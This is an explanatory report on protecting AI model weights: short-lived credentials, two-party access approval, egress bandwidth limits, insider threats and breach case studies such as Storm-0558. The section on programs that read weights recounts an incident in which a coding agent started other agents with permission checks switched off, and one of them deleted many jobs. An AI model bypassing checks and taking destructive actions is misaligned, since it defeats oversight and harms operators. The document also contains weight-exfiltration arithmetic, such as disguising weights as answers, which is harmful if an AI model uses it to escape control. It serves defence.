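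The tampered Claude Code extension added the attackers' public key to the user's `authorized_keys` file and opened an outgoing connection through which they could return, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). On many computers the attack failed because SSH was off. A cluster's login machine always has SSH on, so an engineer who installed such an extension there would have given the attackers access that still worked after she changed her password.

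SSH certificates replace the lists with a signature that expires:

1. In the morning, the engineer runs a command that creates a new key pair on her laptop, preferably in its security chip.
2. Her browser opens the identity provider's page, and she signs in with her security key from a managed device.
3. The identity provider confirms her identity to a signing service. The service issues a certificate that contains her public key, her username, the groups of machines she may enter and an expiry time, for example eight hours later.
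4. She connects to the cluster. Her laptop presents the certificate and signs data from the current connection with the private key.
5. The server checks both signatures, the expiry time and the username. It needs only the signing service's public key, which is the same on all 2,000 machines.

An engineer who leaves the company loses access when her last certificate expires, without anyone having to edit files. The certificate also extends her security key's protection to SSH, which cannot display the identity provider's sign-in page.

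The servers have to ignore `authorized_keys`, or any key added there will still work. They also check the certificate only at login, so a connection opened in the eighth hour can continue for days unless the server closes it. Theft of the signing service's private key would be as serious as theft of an identity provider's.

### SPIFFE identities for programs

SPIFFE is an open standard that gives programs names and a way to prove them. A program that loads training data might have the name `spiffe://example.com/training/loader`. Its proof is a short-lived certificate or signed token. SPIRE, the best-known software for SPIFFE, issues the certificates as follows.

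1. A small program called an agent starts on each machine. It proves to a central server which machine it is on, for instance with a document signed by the cloud provider or a key in the machine's security chip.
2. The data loader starts and asks the agent for its identity through a connection that exists only on that machine. It presents no password.
3. The agent asks the operating system which process is at the other end, which user it runs as and which container it is in.
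4. The agent compares the answers with entries that administrators have registered. If they match, it supplies a certificate with the loader's name, signed by the central server, and the matching private key. By default the certificate lasts one hour.
5. The loader uses the certificate to open an encrypted connection to, say, the service that lists datasets. Both sides present certificates, so each knows which program it is talking to.
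6. The agent fetches a replacement when about half the hour has passed.

In a training cluster, SPIFFE works well for connections between a job and the services around it, such as the dataset catalog, the experiment tracker and the encryption key store, but poorly for traffic between the chips. Chips constantly exchange partial results over a very fast network that usually has no encryption or identity checks, since either would slow the training. Operators protect it mainly by isolating it.

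SPIFFE moves the risk to the registration entries and the machines. If an entry accepts any process running as a particular user, malware running as that user gets the same certificate as the data loader.

### Kubernetes tokens and cloud access

Many clusters use Kubernetes, software that starts programs on many machines and restarts them if they fail. It runs programs in units called pods and gives each pod a service account. Older versions created a token that never expired for each service account, so a token copied from a pod still worked long after the pod was deleted.

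Newer versions of Kubernetes issue bound tokens, which contain the service account's name, the token's pod, its intended recipient system and an expiry time, usually about an hour away. Kubernetes writes the token to a file in the pod and replaces it before it expires. If the pod ends, Kubernetes immediately stops accepting its token.

By default, Kubernetes may make the tokens it automatically inserts into pods valid for up to a year, so that older programs that read the token file only once keep working. An operator who wants one-hour tokens has to turn this extension off. A system outside the cluster may also check only the signature and expiry time, and so accept a token from a pod that has already ended.

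A training job can use such a token to reach checkpoints in cloud storage without an access key. This is called workload identity federation.

1. Kubernetes writes a token meant only for the cloud provider's token service into the job's pod.
2. The job sends the token to the token service and names the role it wants. A role is a set of permissions that a program can take on for a limited time.
3. The token service checks the signature against the cluster's public key, then the intended recipient and the expiry time.
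4. It compares the name in the token, such as `system:serviceaccount:training:run-42`, with the list of names that may use the role.
5. It returns temporary storage credentials, typically for an hour. The job repeats the exchange before they run out.

The same token exchange works between companies if both support it. Cursor could have let a named Fireworks job exchange its token for one hour of read access to the bucket, leaving no long-lived key at Fireworks to steal.

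Step 4 needs the most care. A rule that accepts every service account in the cluster, instead of `run-42` alone, lets a researcher's test job read the finished models. The role should also allow only what the job needs. Run 42 has to write its own checkpoints and read the latest one after a crash, but it has no reason to read another team's model. After a leak of secrets in 2024, Hugging Face announced that it would replace its broad read and write tokens with fine-grained ones (SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform*).

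| Connection in a training cluster | Common long-lived credential | Replacement | Usual lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer to login machine | SSH key listed in a file | SSH certificate | A working day |
| Job to internal services | Shared password in the settings | SPIFFE certificate | 1 hour |
| Job to Kubernetes | Token without expiry | Bound token | About 1 hour, or until the pod ends |
| Job to cloud storage | Access key in an environment variable | Temporary credentials in exchange for a signed token | 1 hour |
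| Supplier's program to a shared bucket | Access key given to the supplier | The same exchange, with the supplier's token | 1 hour |

### What resists the change

Long training runs are the first obstacle. If a job lasts 30 days and renews an hourly credential every 30 minutes, each machine makes 1,440 renewals, and 1,000 machines make 1.44 million. If one renewal in a million failed for good and stopped the job, the chance of at least one stop would be

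1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,440,000 ≈ 76%

Renewing credentials at the halfway point solves most of this, because the program has half an hour to try again if renewal fails. But the program has to support renewal. Some research code reads its credentials once at the start and fails an hour later, and a researcher in a hurry will then ask for a long-lived access key. The job also needs its own identity. If it uses the engineer's, it loses access when her certificate expires at the end of the day.

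Shared file systems are harder to protect this way. A training cluster often keeps its checkpoints on one fast file system that every machine connects to at startup. Many of these systems identify users by a number that the connecting machine supplies, and anyone with administrator rights on that machine can supply any number. An intruder with those rights can read the checkpoints without a credential, so short-lived credentials don't help. Developers can give each project a separate file system, connect only the machines that need it, or encrypt the checkpoints and release the decryption key only to the right job. Encryption slows access somewhat, and the weights are still unencrypted in the memory of the machines that use them.

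Notebook servers combine the risks of human and machine access, because people work in them interactively while the server's identity stays active for days. An intruder can keep requesting new credentials in the server's name for that whole time. Researchers also paste keys into notebooks, and the keys remain in the saved files. A sensible arrangement gives each researcher a separate notebook server with narrow permissions, shuts it down after a few idle hours, and lets it start jobs that use the weights but not read the weights directly.

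The issuing service can also fail. If credentials last an hour and renew after 30 minutes, running programs have 30 to 60 minutes of access left when the issuer stops, and after an hour none can save a checkpoint. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, 10,000 idle chips cost $20,000 an hour. Running several copies of the issuer in different places reduces the risk, and jobs can keep checkpoints on local disks until it recovers. Twelve-hour credentials would outlast most outages, but would also give a thief more time to use a stolen one.

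Automatic replacement can also fail. In August 2026, a routine cleanup program at the search company Lucidworks (2026) began marking active connections for deletion and cancelled credentials that customers' systems were still using. The company stopped the program two days after the errors began. Engineers who have experienced such a failure have an understandable reason to prefer a key that keeps working, so a developer needs to make renewal reliable before it forbids long-lived keys.

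### How long a thief has

Like a stolen session token, a machine credential stolen at a random moment has half its life left on average. That is about 182 days for a key valid for a year and 30 minutes for a one-hour token. How much this matters for model weights depends on how long they take to copy. Copying one terabyte at one gigabit per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At that speed, a thief with a one-hour token can copy at most 450 gigabytes, and 225 gigabytes on average, so most of the weights would be missing and the copy would be of little use.

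The chance that the thief finishes before the credential expires is

chance = 1 − (delay + copying time) ÷ lifetime

or zero if the result is negative. The delay is the time between the theft and the start of the copying. The following figures assume that the thief starts immediately.

| Lifetime | Average time left | Chance of copying 1 TB at 1 Gbit/s (2.2 hours) | Chance of copying 1 TB at 10 Gbit/s (13 minutes) |
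|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 182 days | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 81% | 98% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 0% | 78% |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 0% | 11% |

A one-hour token therefore protects a terabyte of weights well only if the connection is slow, so developers such as Anthropic combine expiry with limits on outgoing bandwidth. Storage services often check a credential only at the start of each request, so a thief may still finish a download that began just before the token expired. Storing a model as many small files reduces how much a thief can get this way.

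Short-lived credentials help a great deal when criminals trade stolen credentials instead of using them at once. Wiz traced two companies' keys that attackers had obtained through one of the breached platforms. In both cases somebody tested the key 30 minutes after the theft. Heavy use began on day four in one case, with about 800,000 calls to AI models in 30 hours, and on day seven in the other, with about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours. Wiz estimated the combined cost at more than $100,000. A one-hour token stolen at a random point in its lifetime would have had about a 50% chance of expiring before the first test, and would have expired days before the heavy use began.

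Other attackers move faster. In October 2026 an intruder used the credentials of Qubole, a data-processing service, to enter its customers' cloud accounts. Sentra, a data security company, found that the intruder had collected 100 passwords and keys in seven minutes (AndreyEx's *Хакеры используют доверенный доступ к AWS для взлома нескольких облачных сред*). A stolen one-hour token would, on average, stay valid long enough for an automated search like this. The token's expiry would then protect the customer only if the keys the intruder found were also short-lived.

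Cursor's case shows the value of expiry at that second stage. Most of the session records in its bucket dated from 2025, so a credential in a typical record was at least nine months old when the attackers tried it. Tokens that expired after an hour would have been harmless by then.

### When the attacker stays inside

Expiry works against somebody who has only a copy of the credential. An attacker who controls the machine or account that renews it simply waits for the next one. The time available is then

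time with a foothold = time until the defender removes the attacker + time left on the last credential

With hourly tokens the second term is at most an hour, but the first may be weeks.

The Hacker News' *UNC6426 Exploits nx npm Supply-Chain Attack to Gain AWS Admin Access* (2026) describes a company that had replaced access keys with the token exchange and still lost control of its cloud account. An employee's code editor updated a plugin, which ran malware that stole a token for GitHub, the service that hosted the company's code. Two days later the attackers used the token to extract the credentials of a GitHub service account. The company's Amazon Web Services (AWS) account accepted signed identity tokens from GitHub, so the attackers could request temporary AWS credentials through the normal exchange.

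The role the attackers obtained was meant for installing software, but it could also create new roles. Less than 72 hours after the first theft, they used it to create one with full administrator rights. They then copied files from storage and deleted production servers. Every AWS credential in the first part of this attack was temporary. The company's mistakes were a GitHub token that had too much access and a role that could grant more permissions than its job required.

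Qubole's customers had a similar problem. They had created roles that Qubole's account could use, and some had left the service without deleting them. Between 14 and 26 October, the intruder used two compromised Qubole accounts to request temporary credentials through these roles, then downloaded data from every storage bucket the roles could open. Playtech's *Hackerii au furat date de la zeci de companii prin conturi AWS* reports that the campaign affected dozens of companies. The temporary credentials would have expired soon, but the intruder could keep requesting new ones.

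The second intrusion at Fireworks may belong in the same category. The attackers ran their own program on Fireworks' development machines. If those machines gave credentials to any program with the right user or container name, the attackers' program could have received them too. Fireworks has not published enough detail to tell. Either way, detecting and removing the intruders within a day, as Fireworks did, would have limited the loss more than a shorter-lived token would.

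Several measures reduce what a foothold is worth, and most of them concern the roles more than the tokens.

- No training or software-installation role should be able to create roles, accounts or keys. After the breaches, Fireworks removed unnecessary privileges and tightened its controls on the creation of credentials. Google and Mandiant have seen intruders create accounts of their own to keep their access, one of them disguised as a tool for reducing cloud bills.

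- Administrators should delete roles for suppliers that the company no longer uses. A monthly list of roles that nobody has used for 90 days would have shown Qubole's former customers which ones to remove.

- A network allow list on the storage system can tie a role to the training cluster's network. An intruder inside the cluster then has to send the weights out through a network that the developer monitors.

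- The issuing service's log records every program that asked for access to the weights. An alert can compare this log with the list of running jobs, and a request from a job that nobody scheduled deserves immediate attention. Uber's alerts missed the theft because the credentials were valid, so an alert on the amount of data or the time of day would have had a better chance.

- After an intrusion, the developer should rebuild the affected machines before it issues new credentials. If it replaces the credentials first, the attacker's program receives the new ones along with everybody else.

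## Anthropic: temporary, two-person access to model weights

Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do with a copied key, but an attacker who controls the account of someone with permission to read the weights can request new ones. To address this problem, Anthropic announced in May 2025 that employees who need the weights of its most capable models must request access and get a second person's approval, and that the access ends automatically after a set time. Security engineers call this two-party authorization, and Anthropic also calls it two-party control. It is one of the main measures in the company's ASL-3 Security Standard.

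### The ASL-3 Security Standard

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary set of rules on catastrophic risk. Until 2026, the policy was organized around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and a model that crossed a capability threshold needed the protections of the next level. The baseline ASL-2 protections had to stop most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For these models, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights."

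Anthropic first applied the standard to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a program of more than 100 new controls and highlights four of them:

- limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights (egress bandwidth controls)
- two-party control of employees' access to weights
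- a rule that company computers run only approved programs
- stricter review of changes to sensitive code

The report also lists security keys, single sign-on and session time-outs, the defenses that mattered most in the earlier cases. Two-party control is meant to protect the weights when these defenses fail and an intruder signs in as an engineer.

All of this is Anthropic's own account. The company said outside auditors had suggested important improvements to its first design, but it did not list them. It also said 5.2% of its employees worked on security, close to the bottom of the 5–10% range its policy expected.

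### One request for access

Suppose an engineer has to find out why a saved copy of a model will not load. Anthropic has published the main elements of its procedure: a security key, a stated reason, a second person's approval and a time limit. The other details below are typical of such systems.

1. She tries to open the file and the storage system refuses. Her job makes her eligible to ask for access, but her account has no permission to read weights.
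2. She opens the access tool, selects the one model she needs, asks to read it for two hours and types a reason, with a link to the fault report.
3. The tool asks her to touch her security key. An attacker who has only her session token cannot get past this step.
4. The tool sends the request to a colleague. He reads the reason, signs in with his own key, and approves or refuses.
5. If he approves, the tool gives her account a role that can read that model and nothing else. The log records both names, the reason and the time.
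6. After two hours the tool removes the role, even if she has not finished. She can make another request.

An attacker with full control of her account now has to invent a believable reason, get it approved by someone who may know what she is working on, and finish within the time limit. Each attempt leaves a record. Anthropic says the rule also makes monitoring easier, because fewer accounts have access.

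If an employee, or someone using her account, copies the model to another machine while she has access, the copy remains after her permission expires. Anthropic did not publish the length of a grant, the rules on who may approve one, or the number of employees who can request one. That last number greatly affects how much protection the rule gives.

### From a 2023 proposal to the 2026 policy

Anthropic proposed two-person access in *Frontier Model Security* (2023), nearly two years before it announced the control. It compared the idea to vaults that open only with two people's keys, and to review rules in food production, medical manufacturing and finance. Nobody would have lasting access to critical systems, and employees would have to ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. Anthropic wanted this for every system that developers use to build, train, host or deploy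 frontier models. It argued that even small laboratories could afford the control and suggested that the US government require it in contracts with AI companies and cloud providers.

The later versions are more specific and cover less. The October 2024 plan, which Anthropic described as non-binding and still shows on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026), added the security key, the smallest possible set of permissions and mandatory review of production code. By May 2025 the control was in use for employees who need the weights, and Anthropic required extra reviews for some code changes. It also said it still had to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, so the rules did not yet apply everywhere.

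In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and stopped organizing it around safety levels. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. It refers to "a number of noteworthy security controls" but doesn't name two-party control. Anthropic may change the specifics if the result is at least as strong, so it could replace two-party control without breaking the policy. However, Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and if a report describes a protection, the company has to keep to the description or report the change.

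The second of these reports appeared on 14 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary on ai.rud.is, lists the report's ten weight-security controls. They still include two-party approval, along with two measures that Anthropic did not highlight in 2025. People with privileged cloud accounts must sign in again every hour, and the systems reject privileged operations from unapproved network locations. The location rule is a form of the network allow list that Snowflake's customers lacked.

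Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten controls in the public version without saying which six, so outsiders cannot tell whether two-party approval has exceptions. The redaction is reasonable because a public list of gaps would help attackers, but it means that only people who have seen the full text can judge the caveats. At least 200 employees receive that text. The policy requires an outside review only if either a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions are significant, or the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one.

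### Managing powerful accounts

Two-party control is a strict form of privileged access management, the practice of controlling accounts that can do serious damage. These include administrators' accounts and any account that can read the most sensitive data.

Companies traditionally gave such accounts standing permission, which lasts until somebody removes it. With just-in-time access, users request permission for a limited period. An engineer's account with standing permission can read the weights for all 8,760 hours of the year. If the engineer instead makes two requests a month for two hours each, the account can read them for 48 hours a year, or about 0.5% of the time. An attacker who takes over the account at a random moment will almost always find that it cannot open the files.

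The engineer requests access every 15 days on average, and an attacker with malware on her laptop can wait and use the permission as soon as she has it. He can also submit a request in her name. Just-in-time access without a second person therefore mainly stops attackers who are in a hurry or do not know how the company works.

Many companies also record what people do with powerful accounts. Users connect through a gateway machine that stores every command, and sometimes a video of the screen, where they cannot edit it. The recording helps investigators afterwards and may deter a dishonest employee, but staff rarely watch sessions live, and one short command can start a large copy. An automatic check can also compare the storage system's log with the list of access grants. If a person's account read the weights when it had no grant, somebody has found a way around the procedure.

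The approval tool will sometimes be unavailable, or a service will fail when no approver is awake. Emergency ("break-glass") accounts cover these cases too. An emergency account that one person can open alone defeats the two-person rule, and an attacker may cause an outage to get someone to use it. The password and the security key therefore belong in separate safes controlled by different people, and staff replace both after any use. Frequent use is a sign that the normal procedure is too slow.

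The approval tool is a target because it can give anyone access to the weights. Its administrator may be able to add an approval to the database, change the list of approvers or edit the code so that the check always succeeds. The owner of the cloud account may be able to bypass the tool and grant themselves a role directly. A developer has to apply the two-person rule to these actions too. For code repositories that contain security systems or model weights, Anthropic reported additional reviews on some changes, cryptographic signatures on every change and named teams that own the critical parts. These measures cover changes to the code, but an administrator's power over the running system needs similar controls. The list of approvers should be stored where the tool's administrators cannot change it.

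### RAND's levels and other developers' rules

RAND's advice on protecting model weights begins with reducing access. Its priorities for leading developers include keeping all copies on a small number of controlled and monitored systems, giving fewer people permission to read them, and making it harder to copy the weights through the interfaces that people and programs use to access a model. The table compares some of RAND's measures with what Anthropic reports.

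| RAND level | Measures on access | What Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Least privilege; security keys for sensitive interactions with the weights | Security keys, single sign-on and permissions that depend on a person's role |
| SL3 | A program against disloyal staff; fewer people and systems with access | Two-party control with a time limit; monitoring of access to weights |
| SL4 | Only approved programs run; hardware limits on outgoing data | Only approved programs run on company computers; limits on outgoing data through the network |

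Anthropic's ASL-3 standard matches RAND's SL3 less closely than it appears to. SL3 should likely stop an employee who has real access but limited resources, whereas Anthropic does not claim that ASL-3 stops employees who can request access to the weights.

Other developers have published similar rules in less detail. In 2024 OpenAI described an internal access tool for its research systems. Access to storage that contains model weights requires approval from more than one party, and permissions for sensitive resources expire unless the user renews them. This design is close to Anthropic's, and OpenAI published it about a year before Anthropic's ASL-3 report. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, also from 2024, included a security level that barred people outside the core research team from accessing raw model files on their own, with exceptions for business need. In 2025 Google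 DeepMind replaced its own levels with RAND's.

Meta's published commitment is weaker. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Meta said it would limit access to its unreleased frontier weights to people "whose job function requires" it. This is least privilege without setting a time limit or requiring a second person, so an attacker who takes over one of those people's accounts needs nothing else to reach the weights. The weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked in March 2023, but Meta had already shared them with outside researchers, so an internal rule would not have covered them.

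These statements show that the largest developers agree on the principle. They are much less useful for comparing the companies' security, because none of them gives the number of people who can request access, the share of requests that approvers refuse, or the systems the rule does not cover.

### How much a second person adds

The value of the second person depends on how often both accounts fall to the same attacker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker takes over any particular engineer's account with a probability of 1% in a year, and that the same is true of any particular approver. If the two events are independent,

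chance that both fall = 1% × 1% = 0.01%

which is one in 10,000. The second person appears to make the theft 100 times less likely.

This figure applies to one named pair. If any of the 40 engineers can approve any other's request, the attacker needs any two of the 40. The chance of that is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ − 40 × 0.01 × 0.99³⁹ ≈ 6%

The first subtraction removes the case in which no account is compromised, and the second removes the case in which exactly one is. Without the two-person rule, the attacker would need only one account and would have about a 33% chance of compromising one. The rule makes the theft about five times less likely, not 100 times.

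A smaller group is safer. With ten engineers, the chance that at least two are compromised is about 0.4%, so RAND's advice to cut the number of people with access matters even for a developer that already has two-party control. Separating the roles also helps. If 35 people may only request access and five others may only approve it, an attacker must compromise one person from each group, and the chance of that is about 1.5%.

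Compromises of the two accounts are also unlikely to be independent. One wave of text messages can trick several people at once, as happened at Cloudflare. An attacker who has taken over one engineer's chat account can use it to send a convincing link to the colleague who approves her requests.

A shared system can link the accounts even more closely. An attacker who controls a company's device-management software, which installs programs on all its laptops, can put malware on both the engineer's laptop and the approver's. Security keys then offer limited help. An identity provider or help desk that can reset both people's accounts links them in the same way.

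A developer can weaken these links. Approvers can use a separate device, such as a phone or a small laptop, that a different team manages. Before approving the most sensitive requests, approvers can call the engineer. Approvers and engineers can also have separate recovery procedures. These steps take time and money but are practical for five approvers.

### Careless approval

An attacker who controls one account does not need to control the approver's account if the approver accepts a false request. Most requests are genuine, and refusing one annoys a colleague, so approvers may stop reading them. This resembles push fatigue, except that the approver is deciding about someone else's access.

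Let r be the chance that the approver's account has also fallen, given that the engineer's has. Let q be the chance that an honest approver spots a false request. Then

chance of theft for one pair = 1% × (r + (1 − r) × (1 − q))

| Chance that an honest approver spots a false request | Independent accounts (r = 1%) | One campaign often reaches both (r = 20%) | One system controls both (r = 100%) |
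|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01% | 0.20% | 1% |
| 90% | 0.11% | 0.28% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.51% | 0.60% | 1% |

If the accounts are independent, an approver who misses one false request in ten makes the theft about 11 times more likely than a perfect approver would. An approver who misses half of them only cuts the risk to about half of what it would be with no approver. If one system controls both accounts, reading requests carefully makes no difference. A developer should therefore check for shared systems first and then improve the quality of approvals.

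Approvers review requests less carefully when there are more of them. The 40 engineers in the example make 960 requests a year, or about four each working day, which a small group of approvers can read properly. If the engineers needed the weights every day, there would be 40 requests each working day, and the approvers would soon stop reading them. So the best remedy is to reduce the need for direct access. Anthropic's 2024 plan included research tools that let staff work with a model without handling its weights. An engineer who wants to measure a model's behavior can send a job to a controlled service and get the results back.

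The request should also show the approver facts that the requester did not write, such as the size of the files, the machine that will read them and when the requester last asked for access. The system can choose the approver, so that engineers cannot always pick a friend who is likely to approve. The security team can also send occasional fake requests and count how many the approvers catch, which would give the developer a measured value for q.

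### Programs that read weights all day

Anthropic's rule covers employees. A company that starts thousands of inference servers cannot have two people approve each one, so an attacker who can run code under a server's identity can read the weights without requesting access.

The second person therefore reviews the code instead, checking each change to an inference server once before the company installs it on every machine. Anthropic's 2024 plan grouped compulsory code review with multi-party approval for this reason, as two ways to remove lasting, powerful access to the weights. Reviewers have the same weakness as approvers, since they tend to accept long changes from trusted colleagues. Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes, mainly to less sensitive files. This gives people more time to review important changes, although an attacker might try to find a change that Claude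 would misjudge.

AI agents blur the line between an employee and a program, because a coding agent that works under an engineer's account may also have her two-hour grant. The August 2026 Risk Report describes a related incident, which ai.rud.is summarizes. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic discovered this from the missing jobs because its monitoring did not cover that employee's agents. The company believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs but has no record that could confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass.

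The summary does not link this incident to any access to weights, but the incident does mean that an approver who trusts the engineer must also trust whatever she is running. A developer can give each agent its own identity without the right to request weights, so that the agent does not automatically inherit the engineer's grant.

Two-party control of weights also doesn't restrict people who use a model through its normal interface. In the Mythos Preview incident of April 2026, data-labeling contractors got a key through a flaw in a data-collection platform and could use the model for about two weeks. Anthropic ended their access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

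### Limits on outgoing data

Some attackers will get permission to read the weights through a careless approval or a hijacked program, but they then have to move a very large file out of the developer's systems. Egress bandwidth controls slow this transfer, and Anthropic described them as the ASL-3 measure most specific to model weights. Unlike a two-terabyte model, passwords and customer records are small enough to send out through almost any connection.

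The control works roughly like this:

1. The developer puts the machines that hold weights in a closed part of its network, where all outgoing traffic passes through a few gateways.
2. It measures the traffic that each service normally sends and sets a limit a little above that.
3. A gateway slows or blocks traffic over the limit and raises an alert.
4. Security staff investigate, and cut the connection if they cannot explain it.

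The time that a thief needs is the size of the file divided by the speed:

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 TB |
|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days |

If outbound traffic is limited to 100 Mbit/s, an attacker with a two-hour grant can send out at most 90 gigabytes, or 4.5% of the model. The attacker can get more out by copying the files to another machine inside the closed network during the grant and sending them out slowly afterwards. The time limit then no longer stops the attacker, so the defender has to notice either the internal copy or the slow leak.

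The limit has to be high enough to let legitimate traffic through. Suppose a group of inference servers sends users one million tokens a second, at about four bytes each. That is 32 Mbit/s, and a thief who could disguise weights as answers at that speed would have two terabytes in just under six days. Research into checking the servers' answers is meant to close this channel. A thief can also shrink the weights first. Storing each number in four bits instead of 16 cuts the file size and every time in the table to a quarter, usually with a modest loss of quality.

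Some ways of copying data out bypass the gateway. A cloud customer can often copy a storage folder to a different account at the same provider without the data leaving the provider's network. The August 2026 list of controls includes restrictions on the location of cloud storage, possibly for this reason. Someone inside a data center could also carry a disk out.

In 2025, Anthropic called its egress controls preliminary. It expected the limits on outbound data to become low enough over time that, even after a serious break-in, a thief would struggle to copy the weights out before someone noticed. It did not publish the limits. Anthropic said that setting them had also helped by forcing it to find out which data was leaving its systems and why.

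The strictest form of this approach is a network with no outside connection. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, Anthropic (2026) said in May that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much such networks would slow its staff, and it planned to run some inference systems in isolated environments soon. It had put less work into the physical security these networks would also need.

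### Insiders who can ask for access

The ASL-3 standard covers criminals, corporate spies and ordinary employees. It excludes state programs that target Anthropic specifically and roughly ten other groups with comparable resources that can develop new attacks on unknown software flaws. Anthropic reasoned that a model at this level should not add much to what such attackers can already do.

The standard also excludes some employees. Under a footnote in version 2.2 of the policy, it covers "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process model weights, but not "sophisticated" insiders, who have lasting access to such systems or can request temporary access. The excluded employees are therefore the same ones who are subject to two-party control.

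Anthropic made this change in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, and described it as minor. Earlier versions explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. The timing raises the suspicion that the company narrowed the standard because it could not meet it, but the narrower claim is also more accurate. An engineer with a genuine reason and an honest approver can read the weights legitimately, and only the egress limits and monitoring prevent her from taking them. The control still makes theft harder, since she has to lie in a written record or find an accomplice.

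The standard still covers criminals who impersonate the engineer, so Anthropic claims to stop an outsider using her account but not the engineer herself. The storage system's log may look the same in both cases, but the outsider has to get past her security key and may not know enough about her work to convince the approver.

This gap will matter more if Anthropic's forecasts are right. Its roadmap describes AI automating the work of large research teams as plausible as soon as early 2027. In version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic recommends that once AI can do this, developers should be able to show that even malicious insiders with the highest access, up to the chief executive, could not do much more harm with a model. It does not commit to meeting this recommendation unilaterally. It aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search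 them for suspicious behavior by staff and AI systems. According to ai.rud.is, the protections in August 2026 still did not cover sophisticated insiders or states with new attack methods, and Anthropic said no frontier developer could yet stop them.

### The staff of cloud providers

The footnote also started an online argument about the companies that host Anthropic's models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own data centers that run AI models and also have their own AI businesses. The footnote refers to access to "systems that process model weights", not to the weights themselves, and some of these companies' executives and technicians can get to machines that process Anthropic's weights.

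Critics argued that Anthropic had a problem whether or not people who can physically reach the servers count as sophisticated insiders. If they do, the standard excludes far more people than a reader would expect, including employees of rival companies. One critic estimated 2,000 to 3,000 people, rather than the 50 to 100 most readers would have guessed. If they don't, Anthropic has to be highly protected against them. The critic doubted that it was, because attackers with unlimited time alone with a machine have often defeated its protections.

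One commenter defended a narrower reading, under which only people with authorized access to the weights are sophisticated insiders, and most of them work at Anthropic. The standard would then cover cloud staff without authorization, and he believed that Anthropic was well protected against them. But he could not explain the footnote's wording and did not know every detail of how the company had checked its partners.

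A second reply was that large cloud providers design their servers so that their own staff cannot read customers' data. Amazon's Nitro system has no administrator login for Amazon's operators, even for maintenance, and an outside security firm found no gap in that claim. A technician standing beside the server therefore has no access to what is running on it. The critic answered that this does not settle what a skilled team could do with the hardware itself. He added that Anthropic had published a paper on what data centers would need to resist physical tampering, which suggested that they did not yet have it.

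The critics are right about the wording, since the footnote covers more than authorized access to the weights. The technical reply is persuasive about the risk from a single dishonest or bribed technician, who would have to defeat the server's design without colleagues noticing. It is less persuasive about the risk from a provider's executives, who could assign a team to take the weights and keep its supervisors away. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including multi-factor authentication, protection against insiders, logs and approval of access to deployed models, but the provider's own management enforces these controls on its staff.

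The August 2026 report lists uneven security among computing providers as one reason that protecting weights is becoming harder. In October, Anthropic added security goals for its computing platforms and for the physical protection of data centers, because it is building its own data centers and running more of its software directly on the hardware. Some of the people with physical access to its models will then be its own staff and contractors.

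## Microsoft and OpenAI: forged tokens and insiders

Security keys and two-person approval both rely on a sign-in system to establish who is making a request. In 2023 a Chinese espionage group used a Microsoft signing key to forge the statements Microsoft uses to confirm users' identities. The group then read the email of senior US officials without anyone's password or second factor. A case at OpenAI raises the opposite problem, an intruder whose identity may be genuine. In October 2026 federal agents arrested one of the company's engineers, whom prosecutors charged with planting a recording device in a conference room.

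### Storm-0558's forged tokens

Microsoft calls the espionage group Storm-0558. The fullest public account of the attack is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a US panel of officials and private experts, interviewed 20 organizations, and Microsoft cooperated fully. According to the board, security companies link the group to Operation Aurora and to a 2011 theft from the security company RSA, in which attackers took the secrets behind sign-in codes that tens of millions of people used.

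In May and June 2023, Storm-0558 read email from 22 organizations that used Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, and from 503 related personal accounts. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, US Ambassador to China Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

In a normal sign-in, Microsoft's identity system signs a token that names the user, and the mail service opens that user's mailbox if the signature matches a public key that Microsoft publishes. Storm-0558 had a matching private key, so it could forge tokens that the mail service accepted. A security key protected victims no better than a weak password, because the forged tokens bypassed sign-in.

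The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June. It paid Microsoft extra for a detailed log of mailbox access and had written its own alert, called Big Yellow Taxi, for unusual entries. The alert had produced false alarms before, but staff investigated anyway. Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and British investigators spent two days collecting victims' devices on a similar theory. Microsoft did not discover until 26 June that its identity system had never issued the intruders' tokens.

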